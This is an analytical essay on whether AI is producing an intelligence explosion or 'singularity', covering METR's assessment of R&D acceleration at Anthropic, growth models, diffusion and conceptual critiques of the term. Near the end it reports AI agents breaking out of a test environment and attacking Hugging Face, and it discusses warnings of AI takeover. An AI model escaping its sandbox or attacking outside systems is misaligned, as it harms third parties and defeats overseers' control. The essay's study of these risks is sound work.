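The best evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

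The doubling in the rate of progress comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and it depends on how the scores are analysed. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different methods gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. METR also warns, according to Infobae, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

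The 80 per cent figure is even less certain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated it from company data, surveys and about fifteen interviews, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence.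 But METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

The report nevertheless weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for Anthropic. It is less clear that the whole field has sped up, because the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

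A laboratory can speed up by hiring its rivals' researchers, buying chips they would have bought, or catching up on their published ideas, but the field as a whole has to produce new chips and find new ideas. Secrecy widens this difference, because a company that hides its methods, as Anthropic did here, forces others to rediscover them. If ten laboratories all double their software once by finding the same improvement, the field has also doubled its software only once. The return to effort is then lower for the field than for any one laboratory, and λ might exceed β within a company but not across the field.

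### A single jump or a loop?

Either the early stage of an explosion or a merely useful tool could double the pace of research. Suppose that AI suddenly triples a laboratory's research effort, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. Progress immediately becomes 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times as fast, so the laboratory's record for the first months would look much like the start of an explosion. But each later doubling of the software takes 23 per cent longer than the last, and after fewer than four doublings the laboratory is back at its original pace.

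Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expects, not on anything it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

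To distinguish a feedback loop from a one-time jump, we would need to see progress speed up again as the models improve, without a matching increase in chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads and gets something close to full automation by the end of 2027. If that happens, human work will no longer set the limit described by Amdahl's law, and the speed of progress will depend on chips and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

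A laboratory could test before then whether extra research effort helps much without extra chips. It could double the number of AI agents on randomly chosen teams, keep those teams' computing power the same, and compare their progress with that of the other teams.

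## Would an explosion in AI research transform the economy?

An explosion in AI research could happen entirely inside data centres, but most of what people buy comes from farms, factories, hospitals and building sites. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent machines would move on from AI research to other fields, solve robotics and make dramatic advances across science within years, and that an "industrial explosion" would follow. Whether it would follow depends on how much total output can rise when only some of the work improves.

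### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform Beethoven as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that pay for musicians still has to keep up with factory pay, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

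A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that output is

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

where K is the amount of work done in the automated part of the economy and L is the amount done in the rest. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If K rises to 10, output rises to 1.82, and if K rises to 100, output rises to 1.98. If K becomes infinite, 1/K disappears and output is exactly 2. An infinite improvement in one part of the economy has only doubled the total.

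The reason is that the automated part's share of spending shrinks as K grows. If the market pays each part according to what a little more of it would add to output, that share falls from 50 per cent when K is 1 to 9 per cent when K is 10 and 1 per cent when K is 100. Doubling K from 100 to 200 then raises output by only half a per cent. Computers are a real example. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

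The limit of 2 depends on the assumption that the two parts can't easily replace each other. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, which earlier measured how well researchers could replace chips, at 0.5. The table compares this with an elasticity of 1 and with perfect substitution, where a unit of automated work is as good as a unit of any other work.

| Automated work, K | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output with perfect substitution |
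|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 500,000 |
| infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

An explosion in AI research could double economic output or raise it without limit, depending on whether its results can replace the things that AI does not improve.

### Automating one task after another

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to an economy with many tasks, where machines do some and people do the rest. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the "weak links" hold back the whole economy. But when machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks.

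This makes automation more powerful than in the simple formula. If people still do a share f of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, output is (1/f)² times its original level. One factor of 1/f comes from more workers on each remaining task, and the other from fewer tasks limiting output. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and automating nine tenths by a hundred.

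The effect on growth depends on how quickly machines take over tasks. If they take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year forever, even though machines end up doing nearly everything. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, workers still receive about two thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

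Now suppose that machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, so that none are left for people after a century. Output quadruples in the first fifty years, growing by an average of 2.8 per cent a year. It also quadruples between years 90 and 95, when growth averages 32 per cent a year, and the formula gives infinite output in year 100. Growth would look ordinary for the first few decades under both schedules, which differ in whether some tasks always remain for people.

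Nobody could supply unlimited machine work, so this infinity only marks where the formula fails. But growth can explode even when people have to build every machine. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite on every date, from a Type II explosion, which is a finite-time singularity in output.

Full automation of goods leads to a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Output is then Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is now the stock of machines. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

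g + sA − d

where g is the growth rate of technology. Suppose that g is 2 per cent, s is 25 per cent, d is 5 per cent and A starts at 0.2. Growth begins at 2 per cent a year. Technology doubles every 35 years, so growth reaches 7 per cent after 35 years, 17 per cent after 70 and 37 per cent after 105.

Automating research can produce a Type II explosion, because better technology makes more machines affordable, which in turn improve technology. Aghion and colleagues find that if people still make the goods, such an explosion requires past discoveries to make new ones easier. They doubt that past discoveries have this effect. In their version of the fishing comparison, AI might be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". They also show that with an elasticity of 1, a Type II explosion is possible even when machines do only half of the tasks in research and half of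 those in production, if technology raises output strongly enough. The economist Phil Trammell found an error in their proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

In their last example, a machine's ability at mental tasks becomes infinite, but physical tasks are still essential. Output then becomes infinite only if the machine can also improve physical work without limit. Computing speed rose by a factor of about 10¹¹ between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. Without a way around such limits, there could be an intelligence explosion without an economic singularity.

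### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. That threshold is definite but demanding, because world output has never grown nearly that fast.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If they can replace each other easily enough, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the economy relies increasingly on the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. In one simulation with a constant number of workers, capital productivity rising by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about seventy years. Wages also grow explosively, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

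Nordhaus first asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the sectors whose prices fell fastest. In data on 89 kinds of American consumption since 1929, they were generally shifting it away from those sectors, as Baumol would predict, but this slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to the production side of the economy, mostly with data up to 2014 or 2015.

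| What an approaching singularity should show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
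| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share rose | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing appear in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The waiting times come from extending past trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, the American economy would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years.

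Later data may have changed some of these results. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted the rest, now about 46 per cent, as capital's share. At his rate of increase, that share would still not reach 80 per cent until the late 2090s. He also found that computers and similar equipment made up a shrinking share of capital in the most recent years he studied, but the boom in data centres has probably reversed that trend. Productivity growth has recovered somewhat, but not nearly enough to turn his productivity result positive.

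A deeper limitation of the tests is that Nordhaus's elasticity describes how well past machines replaced past workers, and he accepts that it need not stay constant. A robot that could do any job would change the elasticity, and nobody could learn that from data on earlier machines. His tests are therefore good evidence that the computers of 1960 to 2015 were not moving the economy towards a singularity, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do research. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published version of Nordhaus's paper, similarly objects that the paper relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

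### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive if world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. They think the chance of this happening by 2100, following widespread automation, is about even.

Their main argument is that full automation would give the economy increasing returns. If machines do all the work, doubling their number should double output even with unchanged technology. It also doubles research effort, which improves technology. Estimates for the American economy imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent, even though ideas become harder to find. Together the two effects multiply output by 2.5, which is enough to more than double the number of machines again. Growth is again hyperbolic, but research conditions need not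 be as favourable as in Aghion and colleagues' example, because machines now make the goods as well.

Growth can accelerate even if land and other fixed resources prevent output from doubling when machines double. It does so as long as doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60 per cent before any improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that resources would limit growth soon. By their figures, sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and roads cover less than 2 per cent of habitable land. Those resources would allow a large increase in output, though the figures don't show how quickly anyone could build the power plants.

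A second argument is that companies could add digital workers much faster than a human population grows if each worker were cheap enough, even without any improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that running software as capable as a person takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one estimate for the brain. At 2023 prices the hardware would cost about $15,000 per worker, and growth would pass 30 per cent a year if people invested a fifth of output, as many countries already do. If it took 10¹⁶ operations a second, the hardware would cost $150,000 per worker, and growth that fast would require people to invest everything they produced. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and a single industrial robot cost around $100,000.

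Even partial automation could cause a burst of growth. The hundredfold increase from automating nine tenths of tasks would produce explosive growth if it took less than about 18 years. Spread evenly over forty years, it would mean growth of 12 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity was a third, output would rise eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might keep that many tasks if AI can't be trusted without supervision, although they don't expect this.

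They also doubt that governments would prevent the explosion. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. This is only one case, and an AI chip factory is much harder to smuggle than the plans for a loom.

The review is weakest where it applies growth models to conditions unlike those the evidence comes from. The estimate of returns to research comes from an economy in which people did the research and output grew by a few per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that nobody has tested the models under the conditions they consider, and they warn against high confidence for that reason. Their case shows that explosive growth isn't absurd, but the even odds they give it are a judgement rather than a result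 of the models.

### Software, chips and factories

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about an economy in which machines do everything, but an explosion in AI research could happen inside a laboratory long before that. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. AI might write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips by running the factories and their supply chains.

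A software explosion could happen on existing chips, so it might involve only one company and barely affect national output. Better chip designs help only after manufacturers have produced and installed the new chips. Making more chips requires mines, power plants, chip factories and their equipment, so an explosion that included all three loops (software, chip design and chip production) would by definition transform a large part of the economy.

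The speed of each loop depends on how long one cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, finds that this generation time is pivotal and that growth that becomes infinite by a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. A laboratory can test a software change in days or weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build. A software explosion could therefore reach its limits before the physical loops completed one cycle. Whether an economic explosion followed would depend on how much faster the resulting AI could build factories.

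The type of explosion also affects who gains power. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, whereas an explosion in all of production would spread it across many countries and industries. A software explosion might therefore change the balance of power the most, even though it would be the hardest to see in economic statistics.

### How quickly can people use what AI can do?

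In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a more capable model is only the first step in changing the economy. Companies then have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. This last process, diffusion, usually takes decades because institutions change slowly. For example, when factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

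Early figures on AI use fit this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Counting users greatly overstates how much of the economy's work has changed.

By 2026 AI had become much more capable, but the economy still looked familiar. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith reported that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and that most people were using AI every day. But productivity growth was decent rather than amazing, AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and slightly more people drove long-distance lorries than a decade earlier. These national figures can hide large changes within particular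 jobs, and they can't show how much growth there would have been without AI.

If slow diffusion explains the gap, output should keep accelerating as organisations catch up, even if AI stops improving. If Baumol's weak links explain it, catching up will help only until AI's part of the work has become cheap, and growth will then depend on the tasks AI can't do. The existing figures fit both explanations. Smith also mentions the more radical possibility that extra intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

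The disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and those who expect an explosion is about whether AI is more like a tool, such as the electric motor, or more like the people who rearranged factories to use it. A company has to reorganise to benefit from a new tool, but an AI worker able to do a whole job could take over with less disruption, and might plan the reorganisation too. So far, AI has mostly been a tool. But even AI workers would need permission to treat patients or sign contracts, and experiments and clinical trials would still take time. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence that AI will spread slowly while people manage its adoption, but weaker evidence about an economy in which machines manage it.

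### Is output the wrong thing to measure?

Imagine that in 2035 the world economy is growing by 4 per cent a year. Machines have solved most of the famous open problems in mathematics and physics, one government could disable any other country's army within an hour, and nobody could shut down the machines that run the power grids without causing a famine. Growth is far below Nordhaus's threshold, but this world closely fits Ulam's description of a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

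This combination is consistent because output is measured at market prices. In the simple formula, automated work can increase a millionfold while output only doubles. If K stood for scientific knowledge, historians of science would consider that increase the largest break ever, but the national accounts would show only a decade of strong growth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to output on the day it appeared. Nuclear weapons transformed relations between states after 1945, but nobody could identify their arrival from a chart of world output.

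*Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) similarly argues that Baumol's effect can slow total growth even while AI transforms whole sectors and makes people much better off, so total growth is a poor measure of how much has changed. This needn't mean that the statistics miss an explosion in output. A study cited by Erdil and Besiroglu found that counting free content, such as online encyclopaedias, would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Output statistics may be quite accurate but still be the wrong way to test a claim about knowledge or power.

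Recent warnings about AI are mostly of this kind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, thezvi considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control over its future during 2027. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Neither claim requires fast economic growth beforehand, so Nordhaus's tests could all be negative the day before humanity lost control. Modest growth therefore should not reassure anyone worried about control.

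Changing the variable makes the claim harder to check, though. People who predict a singularity could cite output if it rises, and knowledge or power if it doesn't, so they have to choose the variable and the test in advance, as with Kurzweil's thresholds. For control, one test is whether people could switch off the most capable AI systems and still keep hospitals, food supplies and armies working. For power, it is whether one company or state could defeat all the others together. Both tests are definite enough to show a prediction wrong, and neither needs a numerical scale. Knowledge is harder to test because it has no agreed unit. Counting theorems, for example, gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a routine exercise.

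### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

In November 2026 Smith argued that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than it seems. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI research would only postpone it. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doubts that anyone could organise one. He also doesn't expect AI safety research to keep up once the explosion begins.

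Even without an explosion, he expects steady progress to produce machines that are superhuman at most things. In his September introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he had written that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027.

Smith's argument is persuasive about the long-run level of technology but less so about control. Two to five extra years could be decisive if they allowed researchers to finish safety methods that still worked on the far more capable machines. Smith assumes that such methods would stop working after an explosion. He may be right, but he gives little reason to be sure. The speed of change also matters. A government with ten years to respond to superhuman machines can pass laws, see how they work and amend them, which it could not do in six months.

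Smith is also unsure what an explosion would mean for the economy, because technologies tend to affect it in local bursts. Once a technology becomes useful enough for a particular business, productivity there rises very quickly and then levels off. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and describes the result as many small, local singularities.

These bursts can produce either steady growth or a sudden jump in total output, depending on when they occur. Suppose AI doubles each industry's output within two years of reaching it. If it reaches the industries one after another over forty years, total output grows by a little under 2 per cent a year, close to the long-run growth rate of American output per person. If it reaches them all at once, total output grows by 41 per cent a year for two years and passes Nordhaus's threshold, even though each industry grows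 by the same amount as in the first case.

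## Is the singularity one concept or several?

Writers have used the word "singularity" for four different things: an infinite growth rate, a laboratory whose work keeps speeding up, an economy growing by 20 per cent a year, and a world that people no longer control. Each idea could be coherent even if the word is muddled. Some critics think we should stop using the word.

### The trilemma

The most systematic argument for this is the philosopher Melvin Chen's *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2023). Chen addresses people who believe a singularity is likely soon and we should act now to make sure it benefits us, or at least does no harm. He argues that they can understand the word in only three ways. If they mean it literally, a singularity is a product of the mathematics and will probably never occur in nature. If they mean it as a metaphor, the data don't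 favour their hypothesis over its rivals. If they mean neither, they are talking nonsense.

Chen concludes that we should drop the concept of the singularity. He accepts that machines might still become more intelligent than people, and that we can plan sensibly for the effects of AI without the concept.

### Is a literal singularity only mathematics?

One of Chen's examples of a literal singularity is water running out of a basin. A simple formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre of the drain, so the speed at the centre would be infinite. As with the breaking drop, the formula fails before anything becomes infinite.

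But the formula is roughly right away from the centre. If water 20 centimetres from the centre moves at 2 centimetres a second, water 1 centimetre away moves at about 40. Someone who ignored the formula because nothing can move infinitely fast would miss a real twentyfold increase in speed.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already complained about this kind of dismissal in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He wrote that the word "singularity" leads people to assume that something must become infinite, and so to ignore the whole idea as unphysical. He also criticised economists who required growth formulas to be plausible at every date. Suppose knowledge X grows at the rate g·X^φ, where g and φ are constants. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and if φ is below 1, it was zero at some past date. The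 economists rejected both results, which left only φ = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg replied that a formula can describe present growth accurately without holding forever. The economists' rule would exclude a formula that worked well for fifty years because of what it implied about the year 3000.

A quantity can also grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, as in Kurzweil's formula for computing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity A that grows at the rate A·log A. It could rise from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million over three equal periods. Chen's objection to the literal reading doesn't apply to such growth, because the quantity is finite on every date.

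### Chalmers's near-literal reading

Chalmers argued that a rapid rise far beyond human levels would deserve to be called a singularity even if it stayed finite. Chen replies that if Chalmers means a literal singularity, he has to admit that nobody will ever observe one, and if he means something less, he is using a metaphor and has to answer the objections to doing so.

A word borrowed from mathematics can acquire a new technical meaning, but this reply depends on the assumption that it must either keep its mathematical meaning or remain a metaphor. The word "current", for example, was once a comparison between electricity and flowing water, but physicists now define electric current as the charge that passes a point each second.

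"Singularity" can acquire a new literal meaning in the same way. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses neither, and instead adopts what he calls the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In his reply to critics, he defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating more intelligent ones. This definition is literal, though it still needs some way to compare intelligence.

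### Do the data favour a rival?

Chen's case against the metaphorical reading targets the argument from acceleration. According to this argument, technical progress has long been accelerating, it will probably continue to do so for several decades, and if it does, it will transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies. Chen objects that the same figures fit Modis's S-curves, on which progress levels off. He adds that growth in nature always levels off and that we have no good reason to treat technology as an exception.

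If the figures fit both curves equally well, they don't favour levelling off either. Like Modis, Chen would need independent evidence of how high the ceiling is. The argument from acceleration requires only several more decades of growth, which an S-curve with a high ceiling allows.

He also cites the slowdown hypothesis of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, which is about how little we know of what intelligence requires. A machine that has mastered eight of the ten abilities that researchers consider necessary for general intelligence seems to be 80 per cent of the way there. If they then discover ten more necessary abilities, all of which it lacks, it is only 40 per cent of the way there, although it has not become any worse. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that general intelligence is near, but it does not show that the goal makes no sense.

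The same is true of Chen's whole case against the metaphorical reading. He can judge that two hypotheses fit the data equally well only if he knows what each predicts. He also suggests that the singularity hypothesis is probably false, which it could not be if it had no definite meaning. If his objections succeed, they show that a claim lacks support, which does not make it incoherent.

They also leave other arguments for a singularity untouched. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation and evolution doesn't rely on acceleration, although Chen finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument that doesn't. Someone could accept Chalmers's argument while giving up every claim about Moore's law. Chalmers even warns against extrapolating hardware trends, because he thinks software is the greater obstacle.

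### Is it nonsense?

That leaves the possibility that the concept is nonsense. Chen cites people who call all talk of the singularity baloney, and a character in a Ken MacLeod novel who calls it the rapture of the nerds. Chen adds that nobody could falsify a claim containing a meaningless notion, so the claim would be pseudoscience.

It would, but he first has to show that the notion is meaningless, and for this he relies on his objections to the other two readings. Those objections show at most that a literal singularity is physically impossible and that a metaphorical one is unlikely, but a claim can be impossible or unlikely and still have a meaning. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly released, because experiments counted against it. No experiment could have counted against it if the word had meant nothing.

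Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century also simply did not come true. The Week reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", but speculation can be meaningful too.

### Can the word mean anything?

Chen's more damaging complaint is that people redefine the word freely. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson used it for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by uneven and dizzyingly fast change. By this definition, the Big Bang, the first brains, farming and industry were all singularities. Chen compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that his words mean whatever he chooses.

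The comparison with Humpty Dumpty is unfair in one respect, because he explains his meaning only after Alice fails to understand him, whereas Hanson gives a definition that anyone can apply. It includes the Industrial Revolution and excludes an ordinary economic boom. But Chen is right that Hanson could just as well write "an overwhelming departure from earlier trends" instead of "singularity". Readers will probably expect a "singularity" to involve superhuman machines, which the shift to farming did not.

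Sandberg found nine meanings in use. The last column of the table shows which of them require minds more intelligent than ours.

| Meaning | What happens | Superhuman minds required? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems create still more intelligent ones in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
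| Superintelligence | Minds more intelligent than people appear | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | No, rapid change is enough |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old one | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing connections bring benefits but also instability, which ends in a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | No |
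| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite on a finite date | No |

No feature appears in every row. Two of the meanings, accelerating change and an inflexion point, conflict because acceleration ends at the inflexion point. In a later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) added that a singularity could be local or global and could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combining these options with the nine meanings gives 72 versions, though some make little sense.

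The list does not prove that the concept lacks unity, because most of Sandberg's meanings describe possible causes, effects or stages of one process. Good's feedback loop, for example, could produce superintelligence, which could accelerate change and make the future harder to predict. These meanings are related, unlike the meanings of "bank" as a lender and as the side of a river. Sandberg thought that writers often conflate elements that probably, but not necessarily, occur at the same time.

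### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

A definition could combine several of these elements. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports the conclusions of Amnon Eden and his colleagues, who had studied the subject since 2009. They had worried that disagreement over basic questions made the concept incoherent. They concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Their previous definition had left out superintelligence because they thought it was implied.

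We can test how closely the three features belong together by looking for cases that have only some of them.

| Case | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips under Moore's law | Yes | No | No |
| The first nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| A superintelligent machine that its makers switch off at once and never use | No | No | Yes |
| The Industrial Revolution | Yes | Yes | No |
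| Chaisson's forecast | Yes | No | Yes |
| A steady rise past the human level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The physicist Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of it per second. He sees a long acceleration from galaxies to life and technology, and he expects superintelligence to continue it. But according to Eden, Chaisson argues that this step need not matter more than earlier ones on a cosmic scale, so he rejects the discontinuity.

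The steady rise comes from a model that Sandberg attributes to Yudkowsky. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, nearly all people score between 95 and 105, and machines gain 5 points a year. Machines take 17 years to get from the mouse's level to the lower end of the human range, and only two more to pass through it. Vinge joked that computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". People who barely notice differences among minds below their own level would see little happen for 17 years and then see machines suddenly overtake everyone, even though the machines improved at a constant rate.

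The three features are therefore logically independent, but there may still be good reason to group them. Strong winds, heavy rain and low air pressure can each occur without the other two, yet meteorologists treat a hurricane as one thing because heat from a warm sea produces all three together. A singularity would be unified in a similar way if superintelligent machines sped up research, and if such fast research, done by minds that people could not follow, caused the discontinuity. If the features have no such connection, Eden's definition is just a list of separate features. Whether the singularity is one concept or several therefore depends partly on facts about AI that nobody knows yet.

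The discontinuity is also less clear than the other two features. Eden uses the word for a turning point in history, which might take hours or decades, and for a limit on what people can foresee. He also suggests that measures such as IQ might stop making sense. One of these can happen without another: a turning point could be easy to foresee, as the end of a long siege often is, and IQ scores could become useless for machines while the future remained fairly predictable.

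Eden and his colleagues also found that the word refers to two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and another in which people do, by enhancing their minds with technology. Both fit the definition, but critics and journalists often mix them up and dismiss one because of problems with the other.

### What are people announcing?

The executives who announced the singularity in 2026 didn't choose among these meanings. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus wrote that nobody knew what the word meant and that, as far as he knew, only he had asked the executives to define it. He then considered several definitions. People have not merged with AI through brain implants or entered an age of abundance. They can still switch the technology off and, in his view, still see some way into the future. AI also doesn't surpass people at every intellectual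 activity, as Good's machine would. In the summer, before the Riemann proof, Marcus thought it could do at most two of the ten tasks he had proposed for a machine as good as the best humans.

Marcus can deny that the singularity has arrived without knowing which definition is right, as long as the claim fails under all of them. But he left out the weakest definition, accelerating change. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a singularity in this sense could have begun at one company. Altman might therefore be right in this sense, but it is far less dramatic than what most people mean by the word.

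An article from the University of Sydney takes the opposite view from Marcus, that the term has a precise meaning and Altman is misusing it. The article attributes to Vinge a definition in which machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. This definition is clear but narrower than Vinge's own account, which also allowed for biological improvement of the human brain.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports another criterion for a singularity. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said that for a singularity, the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These agents were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

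Quiroz-Gutierrez also points to a risk in Altman's idea of a gentle singularity. If the transformation begins while daily life seems normal, people can treat each new AI capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Nothing would then count against the claim unless Altman specified in advance what would happen only if he was right.

### Dropping the word

One remedy is to follow Chen and stop talking about the singularity, which would at least remove the false suggestion that something must become infinite. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) warns that institutions could act as if the singularity had already happened and hand important decisions to systems that are still brittle and limited. Dropping the term might reduce this danger, because the mistake is easier to make when a famous executive announces the singularity without defining it.

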